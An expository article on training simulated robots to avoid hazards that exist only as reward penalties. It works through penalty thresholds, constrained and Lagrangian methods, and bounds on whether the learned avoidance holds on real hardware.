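# Training robots to avoid hazards through reward penalties alone, and whether the avoidance transfers to real hardware

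## Hazards that exist only in the reward

Many robots now learn to move by trial and error in a simulator, a program that computes how a robot's body and the objects around it would move under given forces. They also have to learn to avoid hazards, such as a post in an arm's path or a gap underfoot. One way to teach this is to simulate a solid post and let the robot run into it. Another is to let the robot pass straight through the post but lower its score each time it does. A post that affects only the score is a *reward-only hazard*. Engineers use such hazards because they make learning easier. It is much less clear whether the avoidance transfers to a real robot among real posts, and few trials on real robots address the question.

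In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a target beyond two upright pillars, each 21 cm tall and 3 cm in radius. The straight line to any target runs through at least one of them. If the gripper takes that line, it passes through the pillar without slowing and reaches the target. The program subtracts 0.2 from the score for every time step the gripper spends inside a pillar, and in the simplest version of the task that deduction is the pillar's only effect.

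The method is *reinforcement learning*. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. After each step the simulator returns a *reward*, a score for that step. In Hao's task the reward falls with the gripper's distance from the target, drops a further 0.05 per step to discourage delay, and includes a bonus of 5 on arrival. An *episode* is one attempt, and it ends when the gripper comes within 3 cm of the target or after 100 steps. The policy is a neural network that takes in nine numbers (the gripper's position, its velocity and the target's position) and outputs three, which specify a small movement along each axis. None of the nine inputs describes the pillars, so the network can learn about them only from reward penalties.

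Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise its expected *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards marked down:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With Hao's value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. A smaller factor gives more relative weight to immediate rewards (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

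### Collision bodies and penalties

A real pillar stops the gripper and is also something the gripper should avoid hitting. A simulator handles the blocking and the avoidance separately. A *collision body* is the shape the physics software uses to compute contact. When two collision bodies overlap, the software computes a force that pushes them apart, which changes the robot's motion. A *penalty* is a line in the scoring code that lowers the robot's score without changing its motion.

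*E2DRL* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a four-legged robot using both contact forces and reward penalties in one simulator. Where the simulator models contact, the outward force, ignoring damping, is a stiffness constant times the depth of the overlap. Where the robot's body enters an obstacle, the simulator applies no such force, and the reward falls by an amount that also grows with the depth. The two expressions look similar, but only the force enters the equations of motion.

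Off-the-shelf physics software makes the same distinction. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision*, part of the manual for its PhysX engine, describes simulation shapes, which generate contacts, and trigger shapes, which only report that something has overlapped them. The engine does not allow a shape to be both at once. Hao's pillars are simpler still, because a collision there is only a check that the gripper's horizontal distance from the pillar's axis is smaller than the radius and that its height is between the floor and the pillar's top.

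In simulation, whether an object physically blocks the robot is separate from whether it carries a penalty. In the box-pushing task in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the hazard is a virtual circle that penalizes the robot for entering but doesn't block it. The pillar carries no penalty, but the robot can get stuck against it. The box is also solid, and touching it carries no penalty because the robot has to push it.

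### Three forms of the hazard

The simplest reward-only hazard is a marked region that the robot is penalized for entering. The best-known version comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in 2019 for comparing learning methods under safety limits. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box across a cluttered floor. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei define the "hazards" as "non-physical" circles on the ground with a penalty for entering, unlike the pillars, which are "rigid barriers". Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, laid out 24 of the circles in a grid and penalized their robot one unit for each step inside.

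Whether such a circle is physically realistic depends on what it represents. Grbic and Risi suggest that an unsafe zone might represent a wall or, for a self-driving car, a pavement or the opposite lane. A simulator that lets the car drift through the zone is realistic for the opposite lane, which wouldn't resist a real car, but not for a wall, which would.

A penetrable obstacle has the shape of a real object and occupies the place where one would be. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, used these to teach four-legged robots to climb, leap, crawl under bars and squeeze through slits. They scattered sample points through the robot's simulated body, more densely around the hips and shoulders, which house the motors. At each step the penalty is

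$$v \sum_{p \in I} \left(a + b\, d_p\right)$$

Here $v$ is the robot's forward speed, $I$ is the set of sample points inside an obstacle at that moment, and $d_p$ is how deep point $p$ has gone. The constant $a$ sets the penalty for each point inside, and $b$ sets the penalty for its depth. The speed factor makes the total penalty depend on how far the robot travels inside the obstacle. Without it, the robot could reduce the penalty by sprinting through, because it would spend fewer steps inside.

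The technique can also discourage a robot from using the edges of a course. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) describes a two-legged robot that tended to use the very edge of the terrain when leaping, where a small motor error matters most. A virtual obstacle placed there lowered the robot's reward whenever the robot penetrated it.

In the remaining form, the robot's sensors show a hazard that isn't physically there. In *BeamDojo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a simulated humanoid walk on flat ground while its height map showed stepping stones with gaps between them. When the robot steps on an imaginary gap, its foot lands on firm floor, but it receives a penalty. The simulation leaves out the fall that a real gap would cause, whereas with an imaginary pillar it would leave out the collision.

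### When a collision ends the episode

A designer also has to decide what happens after the robot hits something. A *terminal collision* ends the episode immediately, while after a *non-terminal collision* the penalty is deducted from the robot's reward and the episode continues.

Whether a collision ends the episode affects the penalty for colliding as well as the amount of practice. Ending the episode removes all later rewards, which is a large loss if those rewards would have been positive and a gain if they would have been negative. Hao first made collisions terminal, but a policy with no extra penalty for coming close to the pillars collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training, so Hao made them non-terminal. One plausible reason is that most steps in this task carry a negative reward, and a quick crash prevents further losses.

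If collisions don't end the episode, the gripper can reach the target by passing through a pillar. The success rate may then be high even when collisions are constant, so Hao counts only episodes in which the gripper reaches the target without touching anything. Designers can also end the episode for only some failures. Fan and colleagues do so, with a penalty of 10, when their robot falls over or leaves its corridor, but they let it walk on through an obstacle.

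### Penalties and cost limits

A penalty combines safety and progress into one number, so someone has to decide how much weight each gets. Ray and colleagues raise two objections. First, a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce a given level of safety. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may prevent the robot from learning anything. Second, a fixed penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit the harm done during training, which matters if the robot trains on real hardware.

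They recommend keeping a separate count of violations, a *safety cost*, and holding it below a limit. The mathematical form is the *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$, typically 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and a limit $d$:

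$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

Yang and colleagues write the same problem with both sums discounted. They set the limit at 0, whereas earlier work on Safety Gym allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that avoids hazards in nine episodes out of ten and spends 250 steps inside a hazard in the tenth also meets a limit of 25.

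One standard way to solve the constrained problem, the Lagrangian method, reintroduces the penalty. It multiplies the excess cost by a coefficient $\lambda$ and subtracts the product from the return. The training algorithm raises $\lambda$ while violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below, so the designer chooses the tolerable number of violations and the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ to match. A robot can still drive through a circle that adds to a safety cost as easily as one that lowers the reward, so the same doubt about real obstacles remains.

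### Why designers take the obstacle away

Solid obstacles hinder early training. On stepping stones, the first misstep normally ends the episode, and Wang and colleagues point out that a policy learning from scratch then collects very few examples of correct foot placement. On flat ground with imaginary gaps, the policy receives a penalty for a misstep and can try again on the next step.

A robot can also get stuck at a solid wall during training. Small changes to its policy leave it at the same wall with about the same score, which gives no indication of how to improve. Zhuang and colleagues trained some of their simulated robots against solid obstacles from the start, and those robots never managed the climb or the leap. Robots that began with penetrable obstacles and moved on to solid ones succeeded in 95% of climb attempts and 82% of leap attempts. The gap was small for crawling, with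 93% success for robots trained only on solid obstacles and 100% for those that began with penetrable ones. This suggests that penetrable obstacles help mainly where a robot can't make progress by pushing forward clumsily.

Fan and colleagues have a more technical reason. They train with a differentiable simulator, which calculates directly how a small change in the robot's actions would change the score. Common training methods instead treat the simulator as a black box and estimate from many sampled episodes which changes to the policy would help. The direct calculation requires the score to vary smoothly, and hard contact prevents this because a path that just misses an obstacle and one that just catches it lead to abruptly different motions. Ending the episode at contact cuts the calculation off altogether. With a penalty that grows with the depth of penetration, the simulator can still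 calculate how to change the robot's actions to improve the score, even when the robot is halfway through an obstacle.

Avoiding damage is another reason to use reward-only hazards, but it applies only when the robot trains on physical hardware, where an obstacle that exists in software alone cannot damage anything. In simulation, a robot can ram a solid wall repeatedly and nothing breaks. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists "safe failures" among the attractions of simulation in general, whether or not the obstacles are solid.

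### What randomization cannot supply

Simulators only approximate the real world, so any policy that moves from a simulator to a real robot meets the *sim-to-real gap*, the differences between the two in motion, contact and sensing. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) calls closing this gap one of the field's most pressing challenges. A common remedy is *domain randomization*, which trains the policy across many simulators with varied properties in the hope that the real robot resembles one of them. *Physical AI* (2026) lists textures, friction, mass and latency among the properties that engineers vary. If the policy then works on the real robot without further training there, the transfer is called *zero-shot*.

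*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a 2017 success for the method, in which a vision system trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. It also describes a 2018 case in which varying the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot, and the engineers first had to build a better model of its motors.

But randomization can vary only what the simulator contains. An engineer can change the width and position of a penetrable pillar, or the delay before the robot perceives it. The pillar has no stiffness or friction to vary, because the simulator doesn't model contact with it.

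Leaving the pillar non-solid in simulation is harmless as long as the robot keeps clear of it, because the robot's path would be the same either way. But a gripper that clips the simulated pillar meets no resistance. It loses a fraction of a point and continues to its target, and training may well settle on a policy that does this now and then. On hardware, the same contact can jam an arm or tip over a walking robot, leaving the policy in a situation that its training never included. This raises the question of whether reward penalties alone teach a robot to stay far enough away to avoid such contact.

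## How large a penalty must be for avoidance to pay

Suppose a simulated gripper has two routes to its target. The straight route passes through a penetrable pillar and spends 2 time steps inside it. The detour avoids the pillar but takes 6 steps longer. Every step carries a penalty of 0.05, so the detour adds 0.30 to the total penalty. If each step inside the pillar carries a further penalty $p$, the straight route adds $2p$, so it earns more reward than the detour when $p$ is below 0.15. In that case, a policy that goes through the pillar is not a failure of training, and better training will find it more reliably.

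Deterring a faster crossing takes a larger penalty per step. A gripper that crosses in a single step incurs $p$ only once, so crossing earns more reward than avoidance until $p$ reaches 0.30. Hao's figure of 0.2 per step lies between the two thresholds. With these step counts, it would deter a slow crossing but not a fast one, although the fast collision would do more damage on hardware. The penalty that Zhuang and colleagues use grows with speed, which removes this advantage of crossing quickly.

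A bonus for arriving also favours the straight route. With a bonus of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, arriving six steps later reduces the value of the bonus by about 0.29, nearly as much as the total of the per-step deductions for those six steps. Together they lower the detour's return by roughly 0.59, so even the slow crossing gives a higher return until the penalty reaches about 0.30 per step.

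The break-even penalty depends on the layout, the robot's speed, the bonus and the discount factor. A designer who doesn't want to recalculate it for every layout needs a penalty large enough for all of them.

### When failure is final

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive such a penalty from the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the longest time a robot can delay a failure it can no longer avoid. For example, a car heading for a pedestrian too fast to stop hasn't hit anyone yet, but no sequence of actions will prevent the collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a state *irrecoverable*, and they assume that a violation follows within $H$ steps of entering one. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state.

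In their model a violation is *absorbing*: the robot never leaves the unsafe state, and it receives $-C$ at every step from then on. The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the robot can at best collect the maximum reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the losses begin, which gives a return of

$$\frac{(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}C}{1-\gamma}$$

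In the numerator, $(1-\gamma^{H})\,r_{\max}$ comes from those $H$ steps and $\gamma^{H}C$ from all the steps after them.

After a safe action, the robot can stay safe for good. At worst it earns the minimum reward $r_{\min}$ at every step, for a return of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is better in every case if this second figure exceeds the first. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives the condition

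$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Thomas and colleagues used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and a look-ahead of $H = 10$ in their experiments. With these values and rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ only has to exceed about 0.106. The discounted sum of that penalty over all future steps is about 10.6 at the moment of entry.

The required penalty is small compared with the 100 that a reward of 1 per step forever is worth, because a robot that fails already loses all future reward. The penalty only has to cancel what the robot can collect in the ten steps before it fails. Ending the episode at a violation has a similar effect. *MOPA*, a method for learning under safety limits, relies on the early-terminated version of a constrained task having the same optimal value function as the original.

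### When the robot can walk through

A robot that enters a penetrable pillar takes the penalty, comes out on the other side and continues to collect reward, so the pillar is not an absorbing state. Thomas and colleagues do not treat this case, so the following calculation extends their argument and is not a result from their paper.

Suppose that entering the hazard costs a single penalty $P$. At best, a robot that has taken an unsafe action delays entry for $H$ steps and earns the maximum reward at every step, before and after. Its return is $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma) - \gamma^H P$. For the safe action to be better even when it earns the minimum throughout, the penalty must satisfy

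$$P > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}(1-\gamma)}$$

With the same numbers as before, $P$ must exceed about 111, more than ten times the 10.6 that was enough when failure was final. The difference of 100 is the value of the future reward that the robot now keeps. If the penalty is applied at every step, it must be about 56 per step to deter a two-step crossing and about 111 to deter a one-step crossing.

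Ending the episode at failure doesn't always help. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the robot has no positive future reward to lose, and both conditions require a total penalty of about 111. Ending the episode without a penalty corresponds to $C = 0$, far below this total. This is consistent with the collapse of Hao's early policy when collisions ended the episode.

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They cover the worst case, in which the safe route earns the minimum reward at every step and the unsafe route earns the maximum, and few real tasks are that extreme. In the first pillar example, any penalty above 0.15 per step made the slow crossing unprofitable. A penalty much smaller than 111 may therefore work, but the designer has to know the task in some detail to be sure.

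### How task rewards raise the threshold

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Safe Value Functions*. If a system moves deterministically, and a robot that can no longer avoid failure fails within a bounded time, then there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can. These policies also perform the task as well as any safe policy can. The main proof treats failure as final. They remark that it extends to failures the robot can leave, with a higher threshold, but leave the derivation to the reader. The jump from 10.6 to 111 is an example of this higher threshold.

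In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot loses 1 per unit of time while it drives along a shelf and nothing once it reaches the far end. It can also drive off the near edge, in which case it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls and receives the penalty only when it hits the ground. For their chosen shelf length, robot speed and discounting, their formula gives a penalty threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 39 if it lasts three. The threshold grows exponentially with the length of the fall because discounting shrinks later penalties. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend that if one doomed state leads to another, the penalty should be applied to the first.

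Their other example is a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward is 1 for sitting exactly at the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. They then reward the satellite for being near the target height at any speed. It now earns reward even while passing through that height on its way to crashing or drifting out of range, so the necessary penalty rises to 111 (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). With a different reward, which subtracts 1 for high speed and a little for using the thruster, the necessary penalty is 136.

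The threshold therefore depends heavily on how the designer rewards the rest of the task. Positive rewards in doomed states and negative rewards in safe states both raise it. In Hao's pillar task, the gripper loses reward for every step and for its distance from the target. These negative rewards speed up learning, but they also lower the total reward for taking the safe detour.

These theorems do not carry over directly to a trained robot, because they describe optimal policies and their proofs treat the value of each state as a separate quantity. A neural network estimates all the values with the same weights, so a change to its estimate for a doomed state can alter its estimates for safe ones. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds in this case, and they leave open whether any finite penalty would guarantee safety.

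### Estimating the penalty during training

Few designers know the time to failure in a new task, or the worst return a safe robot might earn. In *ROSARL* (reward-only safe reinforcement learning), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) have the training program estimate a penalty during training. They aim to estimate the *Minmax penalty*, the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the best policy also minimize the chance of reaching one, whatever the task's other rewards. Their theory covers undiscounted tasks in which every episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state.

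Two properties of the task determine the scale of the penalty. The *diameter* $D$ is the longest average time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The *controllability* $K$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 when motion is deterministic and falls towards 0 as chance takes over. The 2023 paper sets the reward for entering an unsafe state at

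$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. In a simple case from the paper, every step costs 1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs no more than an ordinary step, the best policy goes straight there, because one step costs less than two. The longest route takes two steps and nothing is random, so $D = 2$, $K = 1$ and the formula gives −2. Any penalty above 2 does send the robot to the goal. If randomness halved the controllability, the formula would double the penalty.

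The team later weakened its claim about the formula. In a poster also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) say that diameter and controllability give only bounds on the Minmax penalty. They add that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large tasks in general.

Many reinforcement-learning methods already learn a *value* for each state, an estimate of the return from there onwards. The practical algorithm uses these values instead of the formula. It records the lowest and highest values it has seen and sets the penalty to the difference, or to the worst single reward if that is more severe. Whenever the robot enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward for that step with the current penalty. The penalty starts at zero and grows if the robot keeps failing, because the values of states near the hazard fall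 and the difference widens. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the same idea in a shorter form and stresses that it adds no new settings to tune.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the robot's choice a quarter of the time. Reaching the goal earned 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. They ran 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty kept failures low without slowing learning as much as the largest fixed penalties did. The estimate rose when they made the grid more slippery.

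The harder test used the penalized circles of Safety Gym, changed so that entering a circle ended the episode. It compared the estimated penalty, over 10 runs, with ordinary training and with two methods that hold a safety cost below a limit, here set to 0. Robots trained with any of these three alternatives learned to rush for the goal and often hit a circle on the way. The estimated penalty cut the failure rate sharply but also lowered the return. In another test, the robot had to go round one large hazard. Random actions made little difference to its failure rate, though this result is based on 5 runs.

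But they also ran the original Safety Gym task, in which the robot can drive through a circle without ending the episode. Their theory doesn't cover this case. The method still produced fewer violations than the alternatives, which this time had a limit of 25, but it struggled to earn reward while staying out of the circles. This was its weakest result, and it came in the task most similar to one with a penetrable pillar.

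### The penalties that people choose

Published reward functions suggest that designers often set collision penalties far too low. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them closely. For 9 of these, they could compare the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the reward for leaving the car parked. In 7 of the 9, the drive that ended in a crash earned more reward than staying parked.

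They then asked how often a car could crash before each reward function favored staying parked. Suppose that completing a 10 km drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −90. Driving and staying parked have equal expected reward if nine drives in ten succeed, because nine rewards of 10 balance one loss of 90. Those nine full drives and one half drive cover 95 km, so this reward function favors driving if crashes happen less than once every 95 km.

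Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the 9 published functions and compared the results with American accident figures. Even the strictest function would accept a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the 9 came from a racing video game, and they say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

These figures describe the reward functions, and a car trained with one of them might drive better than its reward requires. Still, they show that a plausible-looking penalty is little guarantee of safe driving. Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. That procedure produces a penalty that suits the learning algorithm, but it doesn't require anyone to work out what crash rate the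 penalty implies.

### The case for an enormous penalty

Massiani and colleagues' theorem seems to justify replacing a penalty that is too small with a huge one, such as a million per collision, because larger penalties never harm the optimal policy. In the pillar task, Hao tried penalties 25 and 50 times the original.

A very large penalty can keep training from reaching the optimal policy, because training starts from a very bad one. For example, if a robot earns 10 for reaching its goal, loses 111 for a collision, and collides in half its attempts early in training, it loses about 50 per attempt on average. It would lose nothing by standing still, but then it would get no practice. Moving becomes worthwhile only once the robot collides in fewer than about 8% of attempts. With a penalty of a million, it would have to collide in fewer than one in 100,000.

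Knox and colleagues accept the objection that a strict penalty can leave a policy stuck at not moving. They even say the policy is right to learn this, since it is still too dangerous to drive. But they don't think this justifies a lenient reward. They suggest setting the final penalty according to the risk people would accept in the real world, starting training with a much smaller penalty, and raising it to the final value as the policy improves. Another way to avoid the problem is to start from a policy that can already drive reasonably well.

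Experiments show a milder form of the same trade-off. Thomas and colleagues trained simulated walking and running robots, for which a violation usually meant falling over. When they set $C$ by hand, higher values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots took longer to learn to earn reward. Large penalties also delayed learning in the lava grid. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although their theorem sets no upper limit.

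### Letting the algorithm set the weight

The Lagrangian method tries to find that smallest sufficient weight automatically. After each round of training, it updates its coefficient $\lambda$, which acts as the penalty per violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{c} - d)\right)$$

Here $\hat{c}$ is the average number of violations per episode in that round, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size.

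In the opening example, a gripper that takes the straight route commits 2 violations per episode. With a limit of 0, a step size of 0.01 and a starting weight of 0, each round adds 0.02 to $\lambda$, which reaches 0.16 after eight rounds. This exceeds the break-even value of 0.15, so the detour now earns more reward. Once the policy switches to the detour, the violations stop and $\lambda$ stops rising. Nobody has to calculate the threshold, and the penalty never gets large enough to stop the robot moving.

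However, the penalty weight $\lambda$ stops rising just past break-even. If the gripper later learned to cross the hazard in one step, the straight route would again yield more reward than avoidance, and $\lambda$ would have to rise to 0.30. It would do so during training, but after training $\lambda$ no longer affects the policy, so a change that makes the hazard easier to cross will go uncorrected.

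A limit above zero causes a different difficulty. If the designer allows an average of 1 violation per episode, the gripper would meet the limit exactly by taking the straight route half the time. But it does best by always taking that route when $\lambda$ is below 0.15, and by never taking it when $\lambda$ is above 0.15. At exactly 0.15 the two routes earn the same, so any mixture is equally good, including taking the straight route every time. Massiani and colleagues give a small example with the same structure, where only a penalty of exactly 10 is consistent with the intended risk, but that penalty makes every level of risk equally attractive. They conclude that penalties alone suit tasks where the acceptable risk is zero. To get round this, Jiang, Mai and colleagues propose adding the running total of violations to the state that the policy observes and penalizing only trajectories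 that break the limit, whereas a Lagrangian penalty also penalizes violations that the limit allows.

The method still needs tuning. When Thomas and colleagues ran a Lagrangian method for comparison, they chose one of its settings separately for each robot from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and settled on 1,000 for two robots and 1 for the other two. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also showed in Safety Gym that a limit of 0 doesn't guarantee zero violations in practice.

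Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, criticise most safe-learning methods for depending on careful tuning of a safety threshold. They instead train a second network to estimate the chance of future failure, and shrink positive rewards where that chance is high. They derive a condition on the strength of this reduction that guarantees safety in their model. But the designer still has to choose a number, called the aggressiveness, that sets how far the robot favours performance over safety, though this is more convenient than tuning a threshold.

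The limit applies only to an average, so it can also allow rare catastrophic runs. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* therefore requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero and enforces this with a separate filter that overrides unsafe actions during both training and use.

Finally, the designer has to choose where the hazard begins, because changing the penalty's weight doesn't set that boundary. If the penalty starts at the pillar's surface, a path 1 mm outside it incurs no penalty and is shorter than a path 5 cm outside. Unless randomness in training makes close passes risky, the best policy will skim the surface. Once going around the pillar earns more reward than crossing it, a larger penalty doesn't push that path outwards, and a real gripper that follows it with an error of 2 mm can hit the pillar.

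## When safe behaviour in simulation implies safe behaviour on a robot

Training with simulated pillars is safe because it happens in software, whether or not the gripper learns anything about them. That doesn't show that the finished policy is safe on a real arm. Hsu, Ren and colleagues note in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* that robots trained in simulation without regard to safety tend to behave just as unsafely in the real world.

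### What has to hold

Avoidance learned from a penalty protects a real robot only under five conditions. First, the penalized region has to match the real hazard in position and size. If someone places the real pillar 4 cm to the left of its simulated position, the policy will avoid the wrong spot. The robot's size matters too. Hao's collision check treats the gripper as a single point, so a real gripper whose fingers reach 4 cm from that point could hit the pillar on a path that incurs no penalty.

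The robot also needs a way to know where the hazard is. The program that computes the penalty has the exact position, which is *privileged information*, meaning that it is available in the simulator but a real robot must estimate it from its sensors. Hao's policy receives no information about the pillars' position, so it can avoid them only because they never move. Hsu and colleagues let the layout change. Their simulator supplies the distance to the nearest obstacle during training, but the policy receives only camera images and the distance and direction to the goal, so it needs no map of the obstacles on the real robot.

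The simulator has to model the robot's motion outside the hazard realistically, even if it doesn't model contact with the hazard realistically. A policy that clears a pillar by 1 cm in simulation will hit it if the real arm swings 2 cm closer to the pillar than the simulated one.

Avoiding the hazard must also earn more reward than crossing it, which depends on the penalty thresholds worked out above. Otherwise the policy crosses the hazard in simulation and will command the real robot to do the same.

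Finally, the conditions the robot encounters have to resemble those in training. Suppose a policy always started on the left of the pillars and learned a good route from there. If someone bumps the real arm to the right, the policy has to act in positions it rarely or never practised.

An engineer can check the pillar's position with a tape measure and run a few simulations to see whether the policy steers the robot through it. Judging whether simulated motion is close enough to real motion is harder, and theory is more useful for this.

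### A bound on the real cost

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derive an upper bound on how unsafe a policy trained in simulation can be on the real robot. They work with a safety cost, discounted over time in the same way as the reward. Let $C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$, averaged over a set of randomized simulators, and $C_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ its expected cost on the robot. In simplified notation, their Lemma 4.1 is

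$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim},\pi}\left[D(s,a)\right]$$

The mismatch $D(s,a)$ is the distance between the robot's next state in simulation and its next state in the real world after it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If motion is partly random, the simulator and the real world each give a distribution of possible next states. $D$ is then the *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions, which is the smallest average distance the outcomes in one must be moved to turn it into the other.

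The expectation averages this mismatch over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, with earlier steps counting for more.

$L$ is a *Lipschitz constant*, which here limits how steeply the robot's future real cost can change between nearby states. If $L$ is 2, the future costs of two states 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.02.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the total weight of all the discounted steps, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. The extra factor of $\gamma$ appears because a mismatch in one step affects costs only from the next step onwards.

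At each step of the policy's run in the simulator, the proof compares the future real cost from the simulated next state with the future real cost from the real next state. The two differ by at most $L$ times the mismatch. Summing these bounds over all the steps gives the second term.

If $L = 2$ and the average mismatch is 0.01, the extra term is $18 \times 0.01 = 0.18$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $198 \times 0.01 = 1.98$ with $\gamma = 0.99$. For a policy with a simulated cost of 0.9, the upper bounds on the real cost are then 1.08 and 2.88. Both exceed a limit of 1, so the lemma does not guarantee that the policy is safe, although it may be. With $\gamma = 0.9$, training for a simulated cost of 0.82 would bring the bound down to the limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even a simulated cost of zero would not be enough unless the average mismatch fell to about 0.005.

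Keeping $L$ at 2 in both cases is also generous. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives the Lipschitz constant of the optimal cost as $L_c / (1 - \gamma L_f)$, where $L_c$ is the constant for the cost of a single step and $L_f$ is the constant for the motion, which measures how far one step can drive two nearby states apart. If $L_f$ is 1 and $L_c$ is 0.2, then $L$ is 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ but 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If the same held for the trained policy, the extra term in the second case would be 19.8.

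The lemma also can't certify a limit of zero unless the extra term is zero, so it can rarely guarantee that there will be no collisions when the simulator is imperfect. It assumes that the cost function and the distribution of starting states are the same in simulation and reality, so it doesn't cover cases where a pillar stands somewhere different in reality.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a related bound that has a separate term for different starting states and needs no Lipschitz constant. It measures mismatch by *total variation*, the largest difference between any event's probability in simulation and its probability in reality. When motion is nearly deterministic, even a small error can make this difference large. If the simulator puts the gripper at one exact point and the real arm puts it 1 mm away, total variation takes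 its maximum value.

### What missing contact forces do to the bound

As and colleagues do not analyse missing contact forces, so the argument here is an inference from their lemma. The mismatch between simulation and reality is large inside a penetrable pillar, because the simulated gripper keeps moving where a real one would stop at the surface. But the lemma averages the mismatch only over states that the policy visits in simulation. If the policy never enters a pillar in any of the randomized simulators, the missing forces do not affect that average. This is the best theoretical reason to think that avoidance learned from a penetrable pillar can transfer, and simulated runs alone can provide evidence that the policy stays out of the pillars in simulation.

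Contact still affects the bound through $L$, which limits how quickly future cost can change between nearby states on the real robot, where the pillar is solid. Suppose a real gripper 1 mm outside the pillar's edge slips past, while one that starts 1 mm further in jams and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the future cost is 0 in the first state and about 100 in the second, so $L$ is at least 100,000 per metre. The lemma uses the same $L$ for all states, so the extra term becomes very large even for a policy that stays well away from the pillar.

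A finite $L$ may not exist. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the pillar's surface has no Lipschitz constant, so the formula above does not apply. The formula also fails if contact separates nearby states so strongly that $\gamma$ times the motion constant reaches 1. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) includes an example in which the optimal value has no finite Lipschitz constant even though the motion and the single-step cost both have one. Some randomness in the real motion can help, because neighbouring starting points then have similar chances of contact and so similar expected costs.

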